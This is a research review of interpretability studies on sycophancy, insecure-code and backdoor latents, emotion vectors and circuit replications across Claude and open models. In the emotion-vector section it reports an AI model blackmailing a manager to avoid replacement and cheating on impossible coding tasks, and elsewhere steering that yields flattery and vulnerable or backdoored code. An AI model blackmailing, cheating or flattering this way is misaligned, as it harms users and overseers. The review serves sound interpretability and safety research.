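Templeton and colleagues showed that steering with latents for sycophancy and insecure code changes what Claude 3 Sonnet writes. Other teams later looked for similar latents in open models, using their own prompts and data instead of Sonnet's published examples. They found sycophancy latents that change behavior in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, but there is much less evidence for insecure code latents.

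### Sycophantic praise in Claude 3 Sonnet

Sycophancy is the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. It can mean flattery, agreement with a false belief, or deference, such as giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Templeton and colleagues describe three related latents in Sonnet. One fires on sycophantic praise, such as fawning speeches to emperors and czars. Another fires when a speaker claims to share someone's experience, such as being an orphan or wearing braces. The third fires on sarcastic praise, such as mock admiration for a forum user's intellect.

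The test of the first latent used a message from a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Without steering, Sonnet explained that the saying is an old idiom. With the latent set to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet called the user an "unmatched genius" and predicted that the saying would go down in history. The steered reply both flattered the user and accepted a false claim, so this test can't show whether the latent controls flattery alone or agreement as well.

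### The search in three sizes of Qwen3.5

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, searched the Qwen-Scope dictionaries for three Qwen3.5 base models, with 2 billion, 9 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model wrote a sycophantic and an independent answer to the same requests, following opposite instructions. The requests covered seven situations, including bad plans, false factual premises, pleas for emotional support and requests for harmful help. For each latent j, the researchers calculated

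Δⱼ = mean(sⱼ(sycophantic answer) − sⱼ(independent answer))

over 1,400 pairs, where sⱼ is the latent's average activation on the five tokens of the answer that activate it most. They then selected the latent with the largest Δⱼ in each model, without reading any labels.

Steering confirmed that the selected latents affect behavior. In the smallest model, adding the latent's direction made 128 of 146 independent answers sycophantic (88%), while subtracting it made 109 of 190 sycophantic answers independent (57%). The effect was weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model, but adding the direction still made more than half of the independent answers sycophantic.

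The same method therefore worked at three sizes, but the three latents may not represent the same thing. The models were told to write the sycophantic answers, so a latent could rank first by tracking a gushing tone common to all seven situations. A language model judged the steered answers for excessive flattery and validation, and a change of tone alone could meet that criterion. Comparing the three latents' activations on one shared set of answers would show how closely they correspond.

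#### Training with the latent switched on

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on sycophantic answers while adding the latent's direction to their activations. They reasoned that if the direction already supplies some of the sycophancy, the weights have less of it to learn. After training, they removed the direction and tested the models. The 35-billion model gave sycophantic answers 53.5 percentage points less often than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Subtracting the direction during training had the opposite effect.

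A control experiment repeated the training with three random latents per model. Averaged over three small strengths, the difference in sycophancy between subtracting and adding the selected latent was 37 points in the smallest model, 7 in the middle one and 41 in the largest. No random latent produced a difference of more than 15 points. At greater strengths, though, random latents sometimes reduced sycophancy in the largest model as much as the selected one did.

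Less sycophancy did not reliably lead to more refusals. On 296 harmful requests, the smallest model became 43 points less sycophantic but refused 7 points less often. The largest became 53.5 points less sycophantic and refused only 1.7 points more often, a gain that random latents could match or exceed.

The results were better when each request ended with social pressure, such as an appeal not to disappoint the user. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic answers had cut refusals of these requests by 8 to 28 points. Adding the latent's direction during training recovered more than half of the loss in the 9-billion-parameter model, about 95% in the largest, and more than all of it in the smallest. However, these runs added the direction at greater strengths, so in the largest model they are weaker evidence that this particular latent was responsible.

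### Latents for addressing the user

Sycophancy may depend on a more basic feature, the recognition that the text is addressed to someone. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, tested this in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared prompts with the same content but different cues about the addressee:

- the model's own chat template or an unfamiliar one (chat models only)
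- an instruction to reply to the text or to continue it
- an opinion attributed to the user ("I think") or to someone else ("my friend thinks")

The latents selected for each cue were those with the largest increases and the largest decreases in average activation. Removing these latents' directions from the weights usually made the models worse at working out who a message in a group chat was for, which suggests that the latents help represent the addressee.

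The instruction to reply or continue gave the strongest latents. The table shows how steering with them affected the chat models. In each cell, the first figure is for the latent that favors continuing a text, the second is without steering, and the third is for the latent that favors replying.

| Measure | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 74% / 75% / 85% | 67% / 72% / 75% |
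| Validation of people whom others judged to be in the wrong, in points above the human rate | 41 / 50 / 81 | 25 / 50 / 62 |
| Debate turns before the model first changes its stance | 3.8 / 3.2 / 2.4 | 3.5 / 2.8 / 2.2 |

Across all cues and measures, steering had a significant effect in the expected direction in 58 of 60 comparisons for the Gemma chat model and 54 of 60 for the Llama chat model, but in only 0 of 32 for the Gemma base model and 4 of 32 for the Llama base model. Steering random latents had no comparable effect. However, steering Gemma's "reply" latent also lowered the accuracy of its first answers from 71.5% to 66.6%, so general damage to the model might explain some of the abandoned answers.

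This is a recipe match between models from two companies, with causal evidence in both. It also suggests that chat training connects a feature already present in the base model to sycophantic behavior. This connection did not depend on the addressee. When Sun and colleagues trained Gemma base models to converse with "John" instead of "user", the models were about as sycophantic toward other names.

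### Latents that increase with flattery

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, used degrees of sycophancy instead of pairs. They had the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B write a neutral answer, rewrite it three times, each more sycophantic than the last, and then do the same in the opposite direction. They kept the latents in Goodfire's dictionary whose average activation never fell from one step to the next in either direction.

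Setting selected latents to zero gave an average sycophancy score of 0.33 (on a scale from 0 to 1) across 50 prompts. This matched the best system prompt tested and was lower than the 0.43 for a persona vector.

To see which aspects of sycophancy the latents track, the researchers had a language model rate each answer from 0 to 4 on seven attributes. They then correlated the ratings with the latents' combined activation. The last column shows how much the average rating varied across the seven versions.

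| Attribute | Correlation, selected latents | Correlation, random latents | Range of average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt flattery | 0.75 | 0.19 | 4.00 |
| Over-eagerness | 0.71 | 0.18 | 4.00 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.69 | 0.17 | 4.00 |
| Politeness | 0.33 | 0.21 | 2.40 |
| Submissive language | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Agreement with the user's beliefs | 0.03 | 0.11 | 1.36 |
| Failure to correct false assumptions | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

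The latents clearly track flattery and enthusiasm, but not agreement or failure to correct. Llama may still have latents for agreement and failure to correct, as the rewrites provided little opportunity to detect them. Flattery rose from zero to the maximum across the rewrites, while failure to correct stayed close to zero.

A search of the dictionary's labels would have missed many of these latents. Bohacek and colleagues relabelled one from list markers in German and Russian to lists of effusive qualities, and another from icons in programming to praise that elevates people to legendary status. But the new labels come largely from the most extreme rewrites, which call people omnipotent visionaries and supreme beings. Another selected latent was originally labelled as divine omnipotence, and such a latent would fire on this text even if its usual subject were theology. The new labels describe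 the latents' behavior in this dataset, so the old ones may still be better descriptions of their normal range.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) found a similar mixture in the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole message, which makes the latents more likely to capture the message's general character than particular words. They then ranked the latents by how much more active they were when the model was told to flatter and agree than when it was told to be honest. The top ten included separate latents for compliments, workplace praise, motivational pep talks, friendly farewells, and enthusiastic agreement with the user.

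A latent for jailbroken personas was also in the top ten, with an activation ratio of 49. It appeared in the corresponding lists for evil and hallucination too, so it may respond to any instruction to behave badly. Der and colleagues ranked the latents by activation, not by steering, so the list is evidence of which latents accompany sycophancy but doesn't establish that they cause it.

### One concept or several

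The labels and correlations suggest that sycophancy involves several latents. The evidence is strongest for flattery. Sonnet has a latent for sycophantic praise, Qwen2.5 has one for compliments and flattery, and the latents selected in Llama correlate much more strongly with flattery than with agreement. Qwen2.5 also has a separate latent for agreeing with the user. Sun and colleagues cite research by Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) that also distinguishes agreement from direct praise.

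The steering results show that different kinds of sycophancy can still have a common cause. Steering a single latent for replying to someone made Gemma and Llama more validating, quicker to change sides in a debate and more likely to give up correct answers. This would be expected if several sycophantic behaviors depend on recognizing an addressee, even if they share no latent specific to sycophancy.

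In Gemma, the common cause seems to apply only in some cases. Sun and colleagues switched off a latent for addressing the user and measured the effect on a latent that distinguished sycophantic answers from others. In Gemma's chat model, the second latent's activation fell by 74% on moral dilemmas but rose by 11% on factual questions. In Llama's chat model, it fell by at least 98% on both. Siding with someone in a dispute and accepting a wrong answer may therefore work differently in Gemma.

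The evidence for a match between Sonnet and the open models is limited to a shared flattery label and a loose causal similarity, since steering made both Sonnet and Qwen3.5 excessively flattering in broadly similar ways. The recipe matches and the transfer of a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen involved only open models.

Researchers could easily attempt an example match by running Anthropic's published passages for the praise latent through Qwen3.5. They could also steer the open models on the "roses" prompt and score flattery and factual correction separately. It would help separate flattery from agreement to add one prompt in which the user really did write a good saying and another in which the user states a false fact without seeking praise. If steering with the latent increases flattery on the first prompt but leaves corrections unchanged on the second, the latent represents flattery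 rather than agreement.

### Code errors, vulnerabilities and backdoors in Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues describe three safety-relevant code latents. The table shows what activates each one and what happened when they steered with it.

| Latent | Text that activates it | Images that activate it | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code errors | Bugs and exceptions | None reported | Amplified: invents an error message for correct code. Suppressed: ignores a real bug |
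| Unsafe code | Security vulnerabilities | People bypassing security measures | Amplified: writes code with a memory bug |
| Backdoors | Discussions of backdoors | Hidden cameras and audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers, jewelry concealing a USB drive | Amplified: writes a program that opens a network port and sends user input to it |

The code-error latent fires on misspelled variable names, division by zero, array overflows, invalid inputs and attempts to write to a null memory address. Templeton and colleagues suspect that Sonnet has many other latents for particular kinds of error. In one test, they suppressed the latent and ended the prompt with a marker for a new line of code, and Sonnet rewrote the faulty function correctly. They warn that this result was sensitive to the details of the prompt.

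With the unsafe-code latent set to five times its maximum, Sonnet wrote a C program that reserved only 13 bytes for the text "Hello, World!" and then copied 14 bytes into them, because C adds an end marker to every string. The program also never released the memory. Without steering, Sonnet reserved the extra byte and released the memory.

The images suggest that two of the latents represent something broader than code. A person climbing past a barrier and a program with a security hole share no words or syntax, but both involve a safeguard that fails. Similarly, a hidden camera and a software backdoor both give someone secret access. A counterpart in an open model should show the same breadth, so these latents are harder to match by accident than one that responds only to certain programming terms.

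### Code latents in open models

The closest named counterpart to Sonnet's unsafe-code latent is latent 85,078 in layer 15 of the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, from *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*. Its label describes code-injection attacks, in which an attacker enters text that a website or database mistakenly runs as code. According to the label, the latent fires on both malicious snippets and discussions of web security. Sonnet's latent similarly responds to both vulnerable code and abstract discussion of vulnerabilities.

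This match is based only on the latents' labels, which overlap only partially. An injection attack is text that an attacker enters, while Sonnet's latent also fires on flawed code that a careless programmer might write. A model could easily have separate latents for the two. The Qwen dictionary's training text also included a small amount of insecure code, which might have made such a latent more likely.

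Arditi and Chen found this latent while looking for the causes of misalignment, not of insecure code. Its cosine similarity to the change in Qwen's activations after training on bad medical advice was 0.077, the lowest of their ten Qwen latents. It therefore accounts for about 0.6% of the change's squared length. Their tests don't show whether amplifying the latent makes Qwen write vulnerable programs. Outsiders could check this by using the steering tool on Neuronpedia, which hosts the dictionary.

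Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, approached the subject through classification. They used SAE latents from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B to detect bugs in Java functions, without fine-tuning either model. The best F1 score was 89%, and the method consistently did better than fine-tuned transformer encoders, a type of model often used for classification. F1 combines the share of flagged functions that really have bugs with the share of buggy functions that the method flags:

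F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If half of the functions have bugs, a detector that flags every function has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 67%. That is a more useful baseline than zero for judging the 89%.

The result shows that the latents contain information about bugs, but a comparison with fine-tuned encoders doesn't show whether the SAE itself helps. Testing that requires a simple classifier trained on the same model's original activations, and another trained on word counts and function length. Moustafa and colleagues found that SAE latents were no better than the original activations for detecting lies, and the same could be true of bugs. A classifier may also rely on surface cues, particularly if the correct functions are repaired versions of the buggy ones, because a repair often adds a check or an extra line.

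A classifier can combine many latents that each carry a little information, so good performance doesn't show that a model has a latent like Sonnet's. Many bugs, such as a wrong total in a report, also pose no security risk. Melo and colleagues therefore provide evidence about detecting faulty code, but they don't show a match for the unsafe-code or backdoor latent.

The evidence that Sonnet's code latents recur is weak. So far it consists of a partial label match for vulnerabilities, with no example, causal or recipe match to Sonnet. A recipe match should be feasible, because Templeton and colleagues described how they found the unsafe-code latent. They fitted a linear classifier to latent activations on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs, then looked for latents that separated the two. The million-latent Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries would be good ones to try this on, since both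 the code-error and unsafe-code latents came from a Sonnet dictionary of about that size.

The test programs should come in pairs that differ only in the flaw. They should also include some safe code that resembles vulnerable code, such as code that blocks an injection attack and so contains the same vocabulary. Researchers could then steer with the best candidate latents while the model writes a few hundred programs, count the vulnerabilities with an automatic scanner, and compare the count with that from steering with random latents. In an open model that accepts images, they could also check whether a candidate backdoor latent fires on a picture of a hidden camera.

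## Emotion and circuit studies of Claude repeated on open models

Researchers have also repeated two studies of closed Claude models on open ones. One examined how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions, and the other traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches an answer. Like the persona searches, these repeats are recipe matches, but neither compares ordinary SAE latents. The emotion study used an average direction for each emotion on a fixed list, and the Haiku study used features from transcoders.

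### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started from 171 words for emotions, such as "happy" and "desperate". Sonnet wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The team then ran the stories through Sonnet and averaged its residual-stream activations over each story, from the 50th token onward. The vector for emotion e is

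vₑ = mₑ − m

where mₑ is the average over that emotion's stories and m is the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

This procedure produces a vector for every word on the list, whether or not an SAE would have a latent for it, so finding a "desperate" vector in an open model is not evidence of recurrence. Evidence has to come from how the vectors are arranged and what effects they have.

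In Sonnet, the main direction of variation ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, a dimension psychologists call valence. The second separated calm, reflective states from angry or playful ones, which is roughly what psychologists call arousal. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an older study, the correlations with human ratings were 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by this structure and expected that a simple embedding model might show a similar one. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found the same two dimensions among SAE emotion features.

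Steering with emotion vectors changed the model's behavior. In one test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an AI assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the manager responsible is having an affair. It blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the usual activation length raised this to 72%, while subtracting it or adding "calm" lowered it to 0%. On coding tasks with impossible requirements, steering from strongly against "desperate" to strongly toward it raised the cheating rate from about 5% to 70%. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Sonnet more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher.

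The vectors also affected Sonnet's choices between activities. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity's description raised the activity's Elo score, a rating based on pairwise choices, by an average of 212 points, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

### Does the arrangement reappear?

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed the original method most closely. It used the base version of Gemma 2 27B and 205,200 new stories that Sonnet 4.5 wrote from the original prompt. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used only nine stories per emotion but varied which model wrote them. The table gives the correlations with human ratings.

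| Study | Model tested | Story writer | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B, base | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus 8B | Apertus 8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
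| Van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus 8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |

Van der Ben and colleagues used a different set of human ratings and reported the best layer for each measure, which favors high scores. Even so, valence clearly reappears in all three open models.

Arousal replicated less reliably than valence. In both of the smaller models, it was much weaker with stories written by Apertus than with stories written by Gemma. Hollowell's correlation of 0.67 matches Claude's result, but Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated because the correlation depended on the number of emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, the median fell to 0.43. *Gemotions*, a reproduction on the chat version of Gemma 4 31B, also found valence in every layer it sampled. Its second direction separated stubborn and vengeful states from serene ones, which is not quite the same as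 arousal.

The emotions also form similar groups in the two models. Hollowell sorted Gemma's vectors into ten clusters, as Sofroniew and colleagues had done for Claude, and repeated this with 50 random seeds. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the clusters agreed with Claude's at an average of 0.66. Two runs on Gemma agreed with each other at 0.69, so the match with Claude is almost as good as the clustering method allows.

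The correlations with human ratings are more indirect evidence. If two models' valence axes have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the same ratings, their correlation with each other must lie in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Two measures that correlate with a third at 0.81 and 0.72 can correlate with each other at anywhere from 0.18 to 0.99. Anthropic could remove this uncertainty by publishing all 14,535 pairwise cosine similarities between its emotion vectors, which would not require releasing any weights.

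Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, directly compared open models using 21 categories (20 emotions and "neutral"). Among five chat models from the Qwen, SmolLM, Llama and Mistral families, the rank correlations between models' pairwise category similarities ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The chat version of Gemma 3 1B matched these models less well, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.63.

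### How much comes from the words and stories

Some of this agreement probably comes from shared materials. The studies with 171 emotions used the same word list, and Hollowell also used the same story writer and prompt as the original study. Jeong gave every model the same passages.

Hollowell tested how much structure was present before Gemma processed the stories, by averaging the fixed vectors that Gemma assigns to the tokens in each story. These averages had a valence correlation of 0.48, and their pairwise similarities closely resembled those at the layer used for the main results (0.88, where 1 is identical). The arousal correlation was only 0.18, so arousal depends more on the model's later processing. Gemma learned its token vectors from text, so this is not a model-free baseline, but it supports Sofroniew and colleagues' expectation that much of the arrangement could come from simple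 word associations.

The extraction method can matter more than the model. Jeong compared vectors extracted while a model read about emotions with vectors extracted while it wrote about them. The two sets correlated at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors from different models agreed much better than this when they were extracted by the same method. A researcher who repeated Anthropic's study with a different method could wrongly conclude that an open model represents emotions differently from Claude.

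Comparing the examples that activate the vectors most strongly would not easily resolve this. In Hollowell's test on other text, eight of ten vectors for joyful emotions peaked on the same token, a digit in an anonymized name in one conversation. Just over half of all 171 vectors peaked on a number, punctuation, a space or a function word. The surrounding passages usually fitted the emotion, so the comparison should use whole passages instead of single tokens.

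### Weaker results from steering

*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeated the first part of the Claude study on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors responded to implied emotions much as Claude's did, with the intended emotion scoring highest in 9 of 12 scenarios. They also predicted which activities Llama preferred.

Steering, however, had opposite effects in the two models. In Claude, vectors associated with preferred activities tended to make an activity more attractive, with a correlation of 0.85 across 35 vectors. In Llama, they made activities less attractive, with a correlation of −0.96. Hong argues that positive emotions made Llama reject unsafe activities so strongly that the average fell.

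The correlation makes the effect look stronger than it was. Adding "content" lowered scores by an average of only 4.6 points. Llama's scores covered a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but even adjusted for that, the change is equivalent to about 17 points, compared with 212 for "blissful" in Claude. Hong also steered at a single layer, while Sofroniew and colleagues steered at several. In addition, Hong selected the 35 vectors with the strongest associations, which tends to inflate a correlation. The study therefore failed to reproduce the preference effect, but it is not good evidence that emotions work in reverse in Llama.

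*Gemotions* repeated the blackmail test on Gemma 4 31B, with 100 trials per condition. Gemma blackmailed the manager in 86% of trials without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with "calm" subtracted. These changes are in the same directions as Claude's, but the high starting rate left little room for an increase. Even the largest difference, between 82% and 91%, is about 1.9 standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain it.

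There is better evidence that emotion directions affect other behavior in open models. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), who did not write *No Matter Who You Are*, steered Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models along valence and arousal axes. This could increase or decrease both refusal and sycophancy in all three models. They suggest that words used in refusals and words used in compliant answers have different emotional associations, so steering directly changes how likely the model is to use them. If so, similar steering effects in two models could come from similar vocabulary rather than a shared mechanism for acting on emotions.

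### Circuit features from Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic used attribution graphs to study Haiku. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to a model's output on one prompt, and how they influenced each other. Researchers build one by replacing the model's MLP layers with transcoders. Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the output of several layers. Error nodes in the graph represent whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

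Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind reviewed attempts to repeat this work in a joint post, which Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced the post, which covers open tools for Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B and a small Llama model. It reports that the attempts reproduced many of the original findings, although small models often had less interesting behaviors to study. Goodfire tested the method on GPT-2's mechanism for comparing numbers, which researchers already understood.

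When Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active as an intermediate step and led to "Austin". According to the joint post, attribution graphs can trace such steps. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* built graphs for two questions about capitals in Gemma 2 2B. The graphs had an average replacement score of 0.53, meaning that about half of the influence on the answer could be traced to the prompt and the rest came from error nodes. Replacing the place names suggested that early-layer and late-layer features differ in how well they generalize. The general pattern of reasoning therefore reappears in Gemma, but much of the model's computation remains unexplained.

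Another finding, about hallucination, was that Haiku has features for familiar people and things that suppress its default refusal. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* notes that Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B and confirmed their effects by intervening on them. Those latents were clearest at layer 9, while the post's own transcoder features were spread across layers 4 to 10. Features for known entities therefore reappear in Gemma, but their number and location depend partly on the type of dictionary. Their presence also doesn't show that Gemma has the rest of Haiku's circuit, including the default refusal.

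Neither case matches individual Haiku features with individual Gemma features, and transcoders could make this difficult. In the joint post's section on replications, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen warn that transcoders can "shatter" a model's geometry. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show separate features for particular combinations of numbers, much like entries in a lookup table. Two models could therefore share the helix even if their transcoders divided it into different features.

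### What counts as the same result

Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, proposes five ways in which circuits in different models can correspond:

- **Functional:** removing them changes behavior in similar ways.
- **Developmental:** they appear at similar points in training.
- **Positional:** they occur at similar depths.
- **Relational:** they have similar internal structure and similar connections to other components.
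- **Configurational:** they have similar positions in the space of possible weights.

Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, using four sizes of Pythia with nine seeds each. The heads appeared at similar points in training across seeds and, to a lesser extent, across sizes. Larger models developed them earlier and faster. Trott measured which tokens the heads attended to but did not remove the heads, so the study does not establish that they have the same function.

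Trott's list was meant for circuits, but it also helps separate the claims about emotion vectors. The arrangement of the vectors is a loose relational match, and it has the strongest support. The positional evidence is mixed. Hollowell found a stable arrangement around two-thirds of the way through Gemma 2 27B, as in Claude, whereas valence in Gemma 4 E4B was strongest before the halfway point and then faded. There is also some developmental evidence, because Gemma 2 has the arrangement before any chat training, and Claude's base model responds to the emotion vectors much as the chat model does. Outsiders can't test a configurational match without Claude's weights.

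For safety, it matters most that emotion representations affect behavior in the same way across models, and similar geometry is poor evidence that they do. Jeong compared two small chat models that respond very differently when a user keeps insisting on a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave up its correct answer in eight of ten scenarios, and Llama 3.2 3B in only two. Their emotion geometries still had a correlation of 0.81, close to the average for the five models. An open model could therefore have the same emotion geometry as Claude and still respond differently under pressure.
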